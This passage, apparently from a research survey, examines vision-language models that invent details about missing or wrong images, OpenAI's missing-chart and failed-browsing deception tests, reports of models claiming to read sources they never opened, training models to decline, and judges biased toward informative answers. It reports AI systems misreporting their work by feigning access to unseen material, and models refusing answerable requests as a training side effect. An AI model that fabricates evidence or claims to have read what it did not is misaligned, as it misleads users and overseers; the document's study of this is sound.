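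The loss of accuracy in guess mode matters less for critique than for a benchmark. A lucky or well-informed guess earns a point on a benchmark because there is an answer key, but the reader of a critique usually has no key and has to rely on the reasons given. In mirage mode, those reasons include visual details that do not exist, even when the conclusion is right.

### Why training allows it

Vision-language models learn largely from examples that contain an image, a question and a correct answer. Asadi and colleagues suspect that models often learn to predict the answer from the question and their general knowledge, because this can be easier than using the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* turns this idea into mathematics. Training minimises a loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The paper compares the lowest loss that any model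 can reach with the lowest loss that a model can reach while ignoring the image:

L(ignores image) − L(best) = I(A; V | Q)

Here A is the answer, V the image and Q the question. The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the image reveals about the answer to someone who already knows the question.

Suppose a collection contains yes-or-no questions whose images always determine the answer and whose wording gives no clue to it. If half of the answers are "yes", a model that ignores the images does worse by one bit per question than one that uses them. If 90% are "yes", the difference is only 0.47 bits, and at 99% it is 0.08. The more predictable the answers are, the less training penalises a model for ignoring images. Feedback on descriptions may be quite predictable, since advice to add detail or label the axes suits many of them.

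The formula concerns the best possible models, so it cannot show that any particular model ignores its images. It also does not explain what a model does when there is no image. For that, the paper points out that ordinary training examples always come with a suitable image, so the loss does not depend on how the model responds without one. It then assumes that the model fills the gap with the images it would expect for such a question:

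p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv

In words, the model averages the answers it would give for different images v, weighting each answer by how likely the image seems given the question q. This could account for the invented diseases. People tend to collect and ask about medical images that show something noteworthy, so an expected image is likely to show a disease. But the averaging is an assumption about how models behave, and the paper does not show that it happens inside them.

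### Missing-image tests by OpenAI

Seven months before *Mirage*, OpenAI published a similar test with a much more encouraging result. It removed all images from the prompts of CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, rounds these figures.

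The system card also describes a likely reason for the improvement. During training, OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. For some of these tasks, OpenAI removed an essential part of the user's request. Its example is a question about an image that is not available. The CharXiv test was therefore similar to tasks GPT-5 had been trained on.

This helps to explain how GPT-5 can do so well on CharXiv yet belong to a group that averages above 60% on Phantom-0. CharXiv contains only questions about charts, while Phantom-0 covers many kinds of images that may have been less common in that training. The 9% applies to GPT-5 with its reasoning mode on, whereas Asadi and colleagues also tested versions with reasoning turned off or reduced. The Phantom-0 average also includes models from several companies.

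The two tests may also count answers differently. In Phantom-0, every answer that shows no doubt counts as a mirage. OpenAI's documents variously describe its measure as confident answers, responses classified as deceptive, and attempts to answer. A short guess such as "four" would be a mirage in Phantom-0 but might not count as deceptive in OpenAI's test. For these reasons, neither result gives a general rate for GPT-5.

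Later results from OpenAI were much worse. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), published with GPT-5.2, splits the CharXiv test by how strictly the prompt controls the form of the answer. The table shows the share of responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive, for the reasoning versions of both models.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing chart, strict rules for the answer's form | 34.3% | 88.8% |
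| Missing chart, lenient rules | 34.1% | 54% |
| Web browsing tool that returns only errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary user conversations | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts with instructions such as "Only output an integer", which GPT-5.2 tended to follow even though this left it no way to mention the missing chart. This explanation fits the large gap between strict and lenient prompts. But GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 under lenient prompts, at 54% against 34%, so something besides the required format must have contributed.

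Automatic judges are often instructed to return only a score. A judge limited to a number from 1 to 10 cannot report that the chart is missing without breaking that instruction. If it behaves like GPT-5.2, it will usually return a number, which is then averaged with scores from judges that had their sources.

GPT-5.2 also did much better than GPT-5.1 in ordinary conversations but much worse when charts were missing. A general measure of honesty can therefore improve even if the model gets no better at noticing missing material, perhaps because material is seldom missing in ordinary use.

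OpenAI's 2026 system cards are less informative on this point. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asked for additional context on health questions much less often than GPT-5.2, which OpenAI lists as a weakness when information may be missing. The contents list of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) names no missing-image test, though a broader section, such as the one on alignment, could include one.

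### Unopened links and documents

The same problem occurs with text. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg published an account of ChatGPT evaluating her essays without opening them. Such errors may be harder to notice than errors about a photograph, because praise for a strong voice or an honest tone fits many essays.

A user post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.2 Fabricated Text After Claiming Direct Source Access*, reports a similar incident in which GPT-5.2 claimed to have read a source directly and then made up its text. The user says earlier models reliably told users when they could not access a text. The report is unverified, and individual cases like these cannot show how common the behaviour is.

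OpenAI tested models on questions that required looking something up on the web, using a browsing tool that returned an error on every attempt. In August 2025, it reported a deception rate of 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5. In its December results, the rate was about 9% for both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

For GPT-5.2, this is far below the 54% to 89% with missing charts. One difference between the tests is that an error message signals that something has gone wrong, while a removed image leaves no trace except the question's reference to it. The tests differ in other ways too, so the message may not explain the whole gap. o3's high rate also shows that a model can receive an error and still answer as if it had found the page. A link the model never tries to open is more like a missing image, because it produces no error message.

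### Specific detail as evidence

Specific details are not safe evidence that a language model has examined the material, though people often treat them that way. The inference is reasonable with a human reviewer, who would have to lie to produce such details. Asadi and colleagues collected answers in which Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd, although it had received neither picture. GPT-5 identified kidney tissue on a slide and named the structures that supported this, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the same question with heart muscle and listed structures that fit equally well. When asked to identify an object in the sky, one model described Saturn's rings, another the polar ice cap on Mars, and a third the dark plains of the Moon.

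Specific visual details in a critique are weak evidence that the model saw the chart. Suppose that 10 of 100 critiques are blind, meaning that the chart failed to upload, and that all 90 of the others contain such details. If 90% of the blind critiques contain them too, then 9 of the 99 detailed critiques are blind. That is 9.1%, barely below the 10% the user would have assumed without reading them. Even if only 60% of the blind critiques contain details, 6 of the 96 detailed critiques (6.3%) are blind. The 90% and 60% rates come from studies of questions about images, which did not measure the rate for critiques.

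A critic could be even more convincing than the models in Phantom-0, because it has a whole description to work from and they had only a short question. The museum paragraph gives it the number of bars, their order and their approximate heights, so it can write about the chart at length without contradicting anything the user believes. Most of these details will be correct, because most of the paragraph is correct.

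A model's references to an image are also weak evidence that it received one. Asadi and colleagues found that models introduced invented written text with phrases such as "Based on the image provided". They also found that the explanations models wrote before answering looked much the same with and without an image.

### Prompts that state what is missing

A user who knows that the critic has no source can say so. For the museum paragraph, the request might read:

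> You have the paragraph but not the chart. List the faults you can establish from the paragraph alone. If a point depends on the chart, ask me about the chart instead of stating a fault.

A critic that follows this request can still report that the four figures do not add up to the total. It would then ask whether each figure matches its bar and whether the chart has any notes. Anyone who checks the chart to answer these questions will find both the misread bar and the July opening.

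Turning claims into questions leaves the checking to the user. A blind critic could also ask about every number and label, which would be no more helpful than advice to check the whole paragraph. The questions are most useful when the critic ranks them by how much the answers could change the description. Here, the critic has good reason to put the four figures first because the total does not add up.

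The evidence for such prompts is indirect. One model answered differently in guess mode, after being told that the image was missing, than in mirage mode. GPT-5.2 did far better when its tool returned an error than when the chart was simply absent. Neither experiment tested asking a model to phrase uncertain points as questions. The finding about GPT-5.4 and health questions suggests that users should request such questions explicitly, because a model may not ask for missing information on its own.

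A general warning works less well when the sender does not know whether the right image has arrived. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports results for two such prompts on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Without them, the model produced mirages for 44.7% of blank or wrong images and refused to answer for 1.6% of correct ones. An instruction to abstain when necessary reduced mirages to 7.0% but raised refusals on correct images to 38.0%. Asking the model to decide first whether the image supported the question reduced mirages to 0.8% but raised refusals on correct images to 71.4%.

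These prompts rely on the model to determine whether its input is adequate, and it often gets this wrong. If a program detects that an upload failed, it can report the failure to the model or not send the request. This avoids needless refusals because it does not affect requests that include an image. It does not help when a file arrives but is blank or shows the wrong thing.

The answer format should also let the model abstain. Instructing Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly doubled its mirage rate, from 44.7% to 89.9%, and strict output rules had a similar effect on GPT-5.2. A judge that returns scores could also have an option such as "cannot judge: no chart", and the program that collects the scores could leave those cases out of the average.

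### Training a model to decline

Developers can use training instead of prompts by adding examples that ordinary training leaves out, in which the image doesn't answer the question. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* calls this support completion. The method starts with a question and an image that answers it, then pairs the same question with three unsuitable images: an all-black one, a real image from the same field and a real image from a different field. For example, a question about a chest X-ray might be paired separately with that X-ray, a black image, another patient's X-ray and a photo of a receipt.

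The training has two stages. The first adjusts only the projector, the part of the model that converts image data into a form that its language component can use. For each question, the projector learns to give the correct image a higher matching score than four incorrect ones. The loss is

−log( exp(s₀ / 0.2) / Σₖ exp(sₖ / 0.2) )

where s₀ is the score of the correct image and the sum includes all five. If the five scores are equal, the loss is log 5, or about 1.61. If the correct image scores 0.8 and the others 0.2, it falls to about 0.18. The model does not see any answers at this stage.

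In the second stage, the researchers keep the projector fixed and train small additional components in the language part. The target is the correct answer when the model gets the correct image, and "I can't answer this question from this image because it is blank." when it gets a black image. For either wrong image, the target is a similar sentence saying that the image does not show what the question asks about. The four cases count equally, so three quarters of the examples teach the model to decline.

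The researchers trained ten open models this way, some several times with different random starting points, which produced 15 versions. They tested each version on 1,000 new questions with all four kinds of image. GPT-5.5 judged the answers, using a short caption of the image the model received. Before training, the models produced mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the unsuitable images. After training, they did so for 2.9% to 18.1%.

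The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

| Image supplied with the question | What the figure measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from a different field | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, from the same field | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | Refusals | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Wrong images from the same field remain the main weakness, understandably, because another patient's chest X-ray looks much like the right one. All 15 versions produced the fewest mirages on blank images and the most on these wrong images. This matters in practice because a hospital is more likely to mix up two X-rays than to attach an unrelated image such as a receipt.

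However, the model now also refuses some images that do answer the question. Across the four runs, refusals on correct images ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%, and the runs with the fewest mirages refused the most. The version with the lowest mirage rate, based on InternVL3-8B, refused 44.3% of correct images, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Developers can adjust the balance after training by making the words that begin a refusal less likely. In one run, this reduced refusals from 29.2% to 10.0%, with a mirage rate of 10.3%.

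Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often images are missing. If 10 of 1,000 requests arrive with a blank image, then at the rates in the table, training prevents about 7 mirages and causes about 121 additional refusals. If half arrive blank, it prevents about 368 mirages and causes about 61 additional refusals. A needless refusal may only slightly annoy a user who can try again, while an invented diagnosis can do serious harm, so a hospital might accept 121 additional refusals to prevent 7 mirages, and a photo-sharing site might not.

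Further experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-7B tested which parts of the training matter. Training on only correct images raised the mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%, possibly because such examples teach a model always to answer. Adding blank images eliminated mirages on blank images, but the model still produced them for 91.6% of the wrong images. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images left the overall rate at 77.3%. The model needed training on both blank and wrong images, although randomly chosen wrong images worked about as well as carefully selected ones.

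The first stage's contribution is less clear. By itself, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%, whereas the second stage alone reduced the rate to 6.1% on a separate set of 500 questions. In addition, the paper's mathematical argument applies to a scoring formula that the first stage doesn't use, and training with that formula hardly changed the mirage rate.

The true mirage rates are probably lower than reported, both before and after training, because GPT-5.5 called too many answers mirages compared with human labels. The test images also came from the same process as the training images. The most independent check used the MMStar benchmark, for which the researchers constructed the wrong images in another way. On MMStar, mirages fell from 38.0% to 5.2% while accuracy stayed almost the same.

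### From answers to critiques

All the experiments in this section measured answers to questions, not feedback on descriptions. Training a model to decline could carry over to critique, but a good response looks different in the two tasks.

A model asked a question about a missing chart should usually decline, because it has no basis for an answer. If it is asked to criticise the museum paragraph without the chart, it can still do part of the task. It should report the faulty total, correct any grammar mistakes and withhold judgement only on the bars. A model that has learned to refuse in a single sentence might leave out the faulty total as well. Training examples for a critic would need to combine comments on the text with a statement of what the critic cannot check, and a test would need to measure both.

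Wrong images are a harder problem. Suppose the user attaches the museums' chart for 2024 by mistake. If the user asks about visitors in 2025, the model should say that the chart covers another year. A model critiquing the paragraph would find that none of its figures match the chart, but it would find the same thing if the writer had misread every bar. If it treats each mismatch as an error in the description, it will condemn correct figures, but it may decline to judge the worst descriptions if it takes mismatches as a sign of the wrong image. A title or date on the chart can settle the matter. Without one, the model can only report the mismatch and ask the user whether this is the right chart.

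## A written account in place of the image

If the museum chart cannot reach the critic, someone who has the chart can write down what it shows. Researchers often evaluate image descriptions this way, in three steps:

1. A person or a vision-language model looks at the image and writes an account of it.
2. A program puts the account, the description and the scoring instructions into one prompt.
3. A text-only judge compares the two texts and returns a score, often with a reason.

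A written account gives the judge evidence about accuracy, but only as much as the account contains. For the museum chart, a list of objects (four bars, a title, a note) would show that the chart has a note but not the note's wording. Bounding boxes, which the LLaVA test combined with captions, would give the height of each bar, so the judge could rank the bars. To catch both the misread bar and the missing July opening, the judge would need an account that included the values and the text of the note.

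### Reference captions and CLAIR

Many photographs in research collections already have captions by people, which can serve as a written account of the image. In *CLAIR*, Chan, Petryk and colleagues (2023) gave a language model a new caption and a set of these reference captions. They asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely the new caption and the references were to describe the same image, and to explain the score. The prompt contained no examples or scoring rules.

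This simple method agreed with people quite well. On Flickr8K-Expert, a collection of photo captions with human ratings, the average score of three models (GPT-3.5, Claude Instant and PaLM) had a Kendall's tau of 0.627 with the human ratings. Ignoring ties, the models and the people ordered about 81% of pairs the same way. The best metric that used the photographs had a tau of 0.549, and human raters had a tau of 0.736 with one another. On another collection, MS-COCO, the three models' tau was only 0.374, though this was still higher than the best image-based metric's 0.305.

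The method is much better at catching a caption that belongs to another photograph than at comparing two good captions. In a test with 4,000 pairs, the three models together agreed with people 99.8% of the time when only one caption matched the image. When people had written both captions and both were correct, agreement fell to 57.7%, not far above chance (50%). The best image-based metric reached 64.5% on these pairs. Chan and colleagues explain that it is often impossible to tell from the text alone which of two correct captions is better.

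The question in the prompt is also less demanding than a question about accuracy. A paragraph that gives the science museum 180,000 visitors and a reference that gives it 280,000 could describe the same chart, so a judge could reasonably answer "95" without penalizing the wrong figure. A judge meant to find such errors needs instructions to compare the details.

Occasionally a model replied that it could not judge because it could not see the image. Chan and colleagues treated this as a failed response and repeated the request. The refusal was unnecessary here because the task was to compare two texts. But a program that repeats every request until it gets a number will also discard a valid objection that the reference captions contain too little information.

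### Why a less informative account can help

An account that someone wrote from the image alone cannot tell an ideal judge anything about a description's accuracy that the image could not. An ideal judge with the image could always write the same account first and then use it. In the notation of conditional mutual information used earlier,

I(T; S | D) ≤ I(T; V | D)

where T is whether the description is accurate, D the description, V the image and S the account. The inequality assumes that the writer used no other evidence about what the image shows. A radiologist who knows the biopsy result can put information into an account that nobody could get from the scan.

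Real judges are not ideal, however, and some read images badly. In the earlier example of 100 descriptions, 12 contained visible errors, 18 contained hidden errors and 70 were accurate. Suppose that an account without mistakes covers half of the hidden errors. A careful text-only judge can then reject 21 descriptions and accept the rest, giving the right verdict on 91 of the 100. Suppose another judge has the images but misreads them often enough to give the wrong verdict on one in five of the 88 descriptions without visible errors. It gives the right verdict on only about 82, which is no better than the ideal blind critic. The first judge does better because it can use nearly all of the account, even though the account contains less than the images.

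Whether an account helps therefore depends on how much information its writer drew from the image and how much the judge would have drawn from the image without help.

### Descriptions in the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic judges given a written account of the image with judges given neither the image nor an account. Its benchmark draws on 14 datasets of images with instructions, including photographs, charts and maths problems. Vision-language models answered the instructions, and six of the paper's authors judged the answers. The automatic judges then scored single answers from 1 to 5, chose between two or ranked a larger group.

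For a smaller sample, the researchers removed the images in one condition and in another replaced each with a detailed description by GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. (One passage seems to credit the descriptions to LLaMA-2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5, but these text-only models could not have written them from the images.) The sample had 612 answers to score, about a tenth of the full set, and 425 pairs. The table shows how well each judge agreed with people, with ties left out of the pair results.

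| Judge | Score correlation, no image | Score correlation, description | Pair accuracy, no image | Pair accuracy, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.299 | 0.435 | 86.8% | 87.8% |
| Gemini | 0.108 | 0.120 | 75.8% | 78.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.223 | 0.154 | 64.4% | 59.1% |
| Mixtral | 0.151 | 0.054 | 73.1% | 54.3% |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.126 | 0.060 | 53.7% | 55.0% |

Chen and colleagues write that language models judge significantly better with picture descriptions, but the correlation of 0.435 they cite is for GPT-4V alone. With descriptions, Gemini's scoring hardly changed, and all three text-only models scored answers less like people did. Mixtral also fell from 73.1% to near chance when judging pairs. Chen and colleagues do not explain these losses. Perhaps the weaker models handled the longer prompts poorly, or the models marked down answers for details that the description left out.

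The description improved GPT-4V's own scores considerably but added only one percentage point to its accuracy on pairs, which was already 86.8% without any information about the image. Even that gain is uncertain, because GPT-4V returned a verdict on all 425 pairs with the description but on only 355 without any information. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers say that they skipped an item if GPT-4V repeatedly refused or gave unusable output. If the 70 missing pairs were hard to judge without the image, the 86.8% is too high.

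The paper also claims that judges with descriptions can outperform judges with images when judging pairs. GPT-4V was 77.3% accurate with images across the full benchmark and 87.8% accurate with descriptions on a smaller sample. But its accuracy on that sample was also well above 77.3% with neither, so the sample was probably easier. A fair comparison would need the same pairs in all three conditions.

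These judges are now several generations old. Zou and colleagues credit the benchmark as the first step in measuring vision-language models as judges. Later studies have also removed the images, using newer models.

### Expert findings compared with scans

Medical studies compare an image with a written account of it more directly. In most of them, the model makes a diagnosis rather than judging a description, but they show how much better it does when an expert has already read the image.

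*Impact of Multimodal Prompt Elements on Diagnostic Performance of GPT-4(V)* (Schramm, Preis and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 30 difficult brain MRI cases with confirmed diagnoses. Two radiology residents described the location, shape, brightness and contrast uptake of the main findings. GPT-4V received different combinations of the images, arrows marking the findings, the patient's history and the residents' description, and was asked to name the three most likely diagnoses. The researchers repeated each request three times and counted an answer as correct if it included the true diagnosis.

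| Input | Correct |
|---|---|
| Images | 4.4% |
| Images with arrows | 2.2% |
| Images and history | 21.1% |
| Description | 56.7% |
| Images and description | 60.0% |
| History and description | 61.1% |
| Images with arrows, history and description | 67.8% |

GPT-4V did far better with the description alone than with the images alone, and adding the images to the description made no significant difference. The arrows showed GPT-4V where to look but did not help, which suggests that it had trouble recognising the findings as well as locating them. The comparison somewhat favoured the description, because GPT-4V got at most four slices of each three-dimensional scan.

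The residents also knew the correct diagnosis when they wrote the descriptions. Schramm and colleagues say they avoided terms highly specific to it, but acknowledge the descriptions may still be biased. Someone who knows the answer can choose which findings to mention, so even a neutrally worded description can point towards the diagnosis.

Sometimes an expert's account contains the answer. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs*, collected 4,827 case reports from Eurorad, a European library of radiology cases. A language model identified 2,894 (60%) that stated the diagnosis in the case description. The researchers removed these and tested models on the other 1,933, using only the text. GPT-4o's three suggestions included the right diagnosis in 79.6% of these cases. But the specialists who wrote the remaining reports also knew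 the diagnosis, and the researchers warn that their choice of terms and emphasis may have helped the models.

*Comparative analysis of GPT-4-based ChatGPT's diagnostic performance with radiologists* reduces this problem by using ordinary hospital reports on brain tumours, written before surgery, and deleting any diagnosis that appears in the findings. But a radiologist who suspects a certain tumour is likely to mention the features that support it, so deleting the diagnosis does not make the findings a neutral description of the scan.

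The effect remains large in the more recent *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026), where expert-written text about the images raised the accuracy of four models by 41.5 to 50.5 percentage points. The most useful text was a summary focused on the diagnosis, which raised accuracy by 8 to 15 points more than a separate expert hint about the images. Some of the gain therefore came from an expert's judgement about what mattered, not just from a better reading of the images.

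In a different task, explaining medical images in everyday language, an expert's caption could replace the image almost completely. In *MEDLAYXPLAIN* (2026), when models had the caption, removing the image lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall score by only 0.2 points and raised GPT-5.4-mini's by 1.2. The caption already contained the findings, so the models only had to reword them.

Images can lower a model's accuracy if it reads them badly. In *Multimodal Performance of GPT-4 in Complex Ophthalmology Cases*, GPT-4 diagnosed 47.9% of eye cases correctly from text alone and 38.4% when it also had the figures. Adding descriptions of the figures raised this to 49.3%.

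Newer models read some scans better. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* found that access to the images clearly helped Gemini 3 Pro, helped Claude models modestly and made no significant difference for GPT-5.1. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes quizzes on brain scans in which OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored above 90% whether it had the text, the images or both, so the written account had almost no advantage left there. But the five models in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, which included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, were nearly perfect at recognising the type of scan and the part of the body but much less dependable at finding and locating lesions, which is the ability a judge of a radiology report needs more.

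A model can also write the account, with mixed results. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning made models worse on medical images, and that descriptions from an expert-level model largely offset the loss. In *Medical thinking with multiple images*, by contrast, models consistently became less accurate when they wrote their own descriptions and relied on them. Their descriptions often omitted the side of the body, the exact location or an important pattern. This fits the argument about imperfect judges, because a better reader's description adds information the model could not get for itself, while the model's own description can only repeat or lose what it had already seen.

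The large gains in diagnosis may not carry over to critique. An expert who describes a scan for a diagnosis knows which features matter. Someone who describes the museum chart without reading the paragraph does not know that the paragraph's mistake concerns the science museum, and may mention only the history museum's lead. If the writer has read the paragraph and noticed the mistake, the description will probably include the right figure, but the writer will already have found the mistake that the judge was meant to find.

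### Omissions, copied errors and shared authorship

Suppose the account of the museum chart is a table of the four visitor counts, and a new version of the paragraph correctly adds that the maritime museum opened in July. A judge that treats the table as complete will find no support for the new sentence, call it an invention and penalise it, even though it is the most useful sentence in the paragraph. This will happen more often to descriptions that cover more.

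A judge can avoid penalizing accurate details that the account omits by labeling each statement supported, contradicted or not covered, and counting only contradictions as errors. However, invented details that the account doesn't mention, such as a sentence on ticket prices, are also labeled "not covered". Someone has to check the chart to tell them apart from accurate details that the account's writer left out.

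Mistakes in the account cause a different problem. If the account's writer also misreads the science museum's bar as 180,000, the judge will mark that figure as correct in the original paragraph and mark the right figure as wrong in a corrected version.

Even a mostly accurate account can lead a judge to flag many correct figures. If descriptions contain 100 figures, 10 of them wrong, and the account independently gets 10% of the same figures wrong, a judge that flags every disagreement will flag 9 figures where only the description is wrong and 9 where only the account is wrong. It will also flag the one figure that both get wrong, if the two errors differ. About half of the flags are therefore on correct figures. If the account gets only 1% wrong, about 10 flags are justified and about one is not. An account needs to be much more accurate than the descriptions checked against it.

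A judge may still follow the text even when it is also given the image. *ModaLens* (2026) gave the medical model MedGemma-27B an image with its full report and asked about a finding. Replacing the image with another one while keeping the report changed only 44 of 3,199 answers (1.38%). This tested one model on answering questions, not on critique. Still, a model that relies so heavily on a report is unlikely to use the image to correct a mistake in it.

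Comparing two written accounts of an image can miss mistakes when the same model wrote both. Suppose that two models each misread 20 of 100 charts. If their mistakes are independent, on average both models read 64 charts correctly and both misread 4. Even if they make the same mistake on all 4, only 4 of the 68 matching pairs of accounts, about 6%, are wrong. If one model writes both accounts and misreads the same 20 charts in the same way each time, the accounts match on all 100 charts and 20% of the matches are wrong. This is the same as the model's error rate on a single account, so a match provides no extra evidence that an account is correct. Models with similar training probably fall somewhere between these cases.

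This may have affected the results of Chen and colleagues. GPT-4V wrote the picture descriptions and some of the answers being judged, and it was also the most successful judge. If it misread an image the same way in its description and its answer, the description would have supported the wrong answer.

### Theia's deliberately blind judge

In *Theia*, Giano, Severini and colleagues (2026) deliberately withheld the images from their judge. They wanted captions for 100,000 photographs of fires, floods and other incidents so that developers could train small models without the originals. In such training, the captions guide the creation of substitute images, so any information missing from the text is lost. A judge that sees only the text has the same limitation. The researchers also did not want the judge to add its own reading of the photograph to those of the models that wrote the captions.

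A small and a larger model from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family each captioned every photograph. In one of its two tasks, a third model from the same family compared the two captions and rated how well they agreed on the objects, their positions and actions, the level of detail and the overall meaning. It was told that it would not see the image and should not decide which caption was right. The average agreement was 78.65 out of 100.

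As the instructions make clear, that number measures consistency between two related models, not accuracy. Two captions can agree closely because both omit the same thing. For the judge's second task, Giano and colleagues took the labels that people had given the photographs, such as "on fire" or "car accident", and asked the judge whether each caption described them. The smaller model's captions had a recall of 46.0% and the larger model's 46.9%, so each model left out more than half of the incidents in the human labels.

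The label check gives the judge some outside evidence, because people who had seen the photographs supplied the labels. But it covers only 43 categories. A caption could put a burning car on the wrong side of the road, or get its colour wrong, and still pass.

A missing label is also hard to interpret. The smaller model's recall was 84.6% for "on fire" but 3.7% for "earthquake" and 0.9% for "storm surge". A photograph of a collapsed building may not show why it collapsed, so a caption that doesn't mention an earthquake may be appropriately cautious. The model may also have overlooked visible evidence of an earthquake, and the blind judge cannot distinguish between these two cases.

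Precision was higher, at 77.6% for the smaller model, so when a caption mentioned one of the incidents, the human labels usually included it. Some of the remaining cases were errors in the labels. Giano and colleagues found photographs of bicycle accidents that both people and the judge should have counted, but the labels did not include them, so accurate captions were marked as false positives. The omission problem therefore applies to lists of labels too.

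The researchers conclude that the true precision and recall must be higher than their figures. Their evidence does not quite establish this, because they looked for labelling mistakes only where the caption and the label disagreed. They could find wrong labels that made the captions look worse than they were, but would miss any wrong label that happened to match a wrong caption and made the results look better.

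The clearest example of this judge's limits is a photograph that the smaller model described as a pleasure boat partly submerged in dark water, and the larger model as the wreck of a military aircraft on dark ground. A blind judge can tell that these captions conflict but not which is correct, because both are coherent and neither is implausible. Giano and colleagues could see from the photograph that it showed an aircraft. If the boat caption had served as the account, a judge would have marked the correct caption as wrong.

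## How much judges with the image use it

A judge with the photograph could have settled whether Theia's two captions described a boat or an aircraft, but only if it used the photograph. A judge given an image can still choose the answer that sounds better without comparing either answer with the image. The verdict alone doesn't show whether the judge used the image, so researchers run the judge with and without the images and compare the results.

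### The image reliance score

Zou and colleagues call the difference between the two runs the image reliance score (IRS):

IRS = Acc(with the image) − Acc(without the image)

They measured it on two benchmarks in which people had picked the better of two answers to a question about an image. One is the benchmark by Chen and colleagues described in the previous section. The other, VL-RewardBench, has 1,247 pairs and includes only cases that several smaller models got wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent and the IRS in percentage points.

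| Judge | Chen and colleagues: without image | With | IRS | VL-RewardBench: without image | With | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.46 | 66.45 | 0.99 | 57.92 | 61.12 | 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.94 | 66.92 | 1.98 | 53.71 | 56.25 | 2.54 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 62.46 | 65.28 | 2.82 | 55.44 | 59.46 | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.32 | 56.21 | 2.89 | 42.63 | 44.76 | 2.13 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.96 | 58.95 | −1.01 | 46.31 | 48.83 | 2.52 |
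| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.48 | 65.35 | −0.13 | 54.13 | 56.01 | 1.88 |

The images never added much more than four points, and two judges did slightly better on the first benchmark without them. GPT-4o's 3.2-point gain on VL-RewardBench equals about 40 pairs.

These differences look smaller than they are, because a judge that guesses already gets half of the pairs right. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), a paper on how vision-language models learn to use images, corrects for this with the ratio

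(a_blind − c) / (a_image − c)

where a_blind and a_image are the accuracies without and with the image and c is the chance level. The correction can matter a great deal. A small model kept 83% of its accuracy without images on one benchmark and 85% on another, but after the correction the figures were 27% and 66%. With c at 50%, GPT-4o's ratio is 0.94 on the benchmark by Chen and colleagues and 0.71 on VL-RewardBench. On the second benchmark, then, the images account for 29% of what GPT-4o achieved beyond guessing. That is more than "three points" suggests, though most of its success still came from the text.

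### A preference for the more informative answer

One question in the data is about the name of a park in a picture. The first answer is that the picture does not show the name. The second gives a name and says it is inscribed on a bench. No name is visible, so people preferred the first answer, but the judge chose the second. When Zou and colleagues asked the same model the question directly, it correctly answered that the picture does not show the name.

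They attribute such verdicts to informativeness bias. An answer is informative to the extent that it goes beyond a minimal reply, for example by adding explanations, facts or context. To measure the bias, they had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair from the text alone. Human annotators made the same choice in 91 of 100 sampled pairs from one benchmark and 94 of 100 from the other. The researchers then split the pairs into two subsets. In the informativeness-driven subset, people preferred the more informative answer. In the correctness-driven subset, they preferred the less informative one, usually because the other contained a mistake. The bias is the difference in the judge's accuracy:

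IB = Acc(informativeness-driven) − Acc(correctness-driven)

On the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of the informativeness-driven pairs and 26.3% of the correctness-driven ones. The difference, 59.0 points, is its bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79.9% and 39.3%, a bias of 40.6 points. Some judges fell outside the paper's headline range of 40.6 to 59.0 points. Phi-4-multimodal, a small Microsoft model, had a bias of 29.5 points, and LLaVA-1.6-34B had a bias of 60.2.

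When the less informative answer was better, GPT-4o picked it only 26.3% of the time, even with the image. Random guessing would achieve 50%. The overall accuracy hides this because only 32% of the pairs are correctness-driven. Balancing the two subsets lowered the judges' accuracy to around 55%.

Zou and colleagues consider the balanced figure closer to the judges' real performance, but that depends on the descriptions being judged. If careful people wrote them, the extra details will mostly be right, and a preference for detail will do little harm. The preference will do more harm if the descriptions came from a model that tends to invent details.

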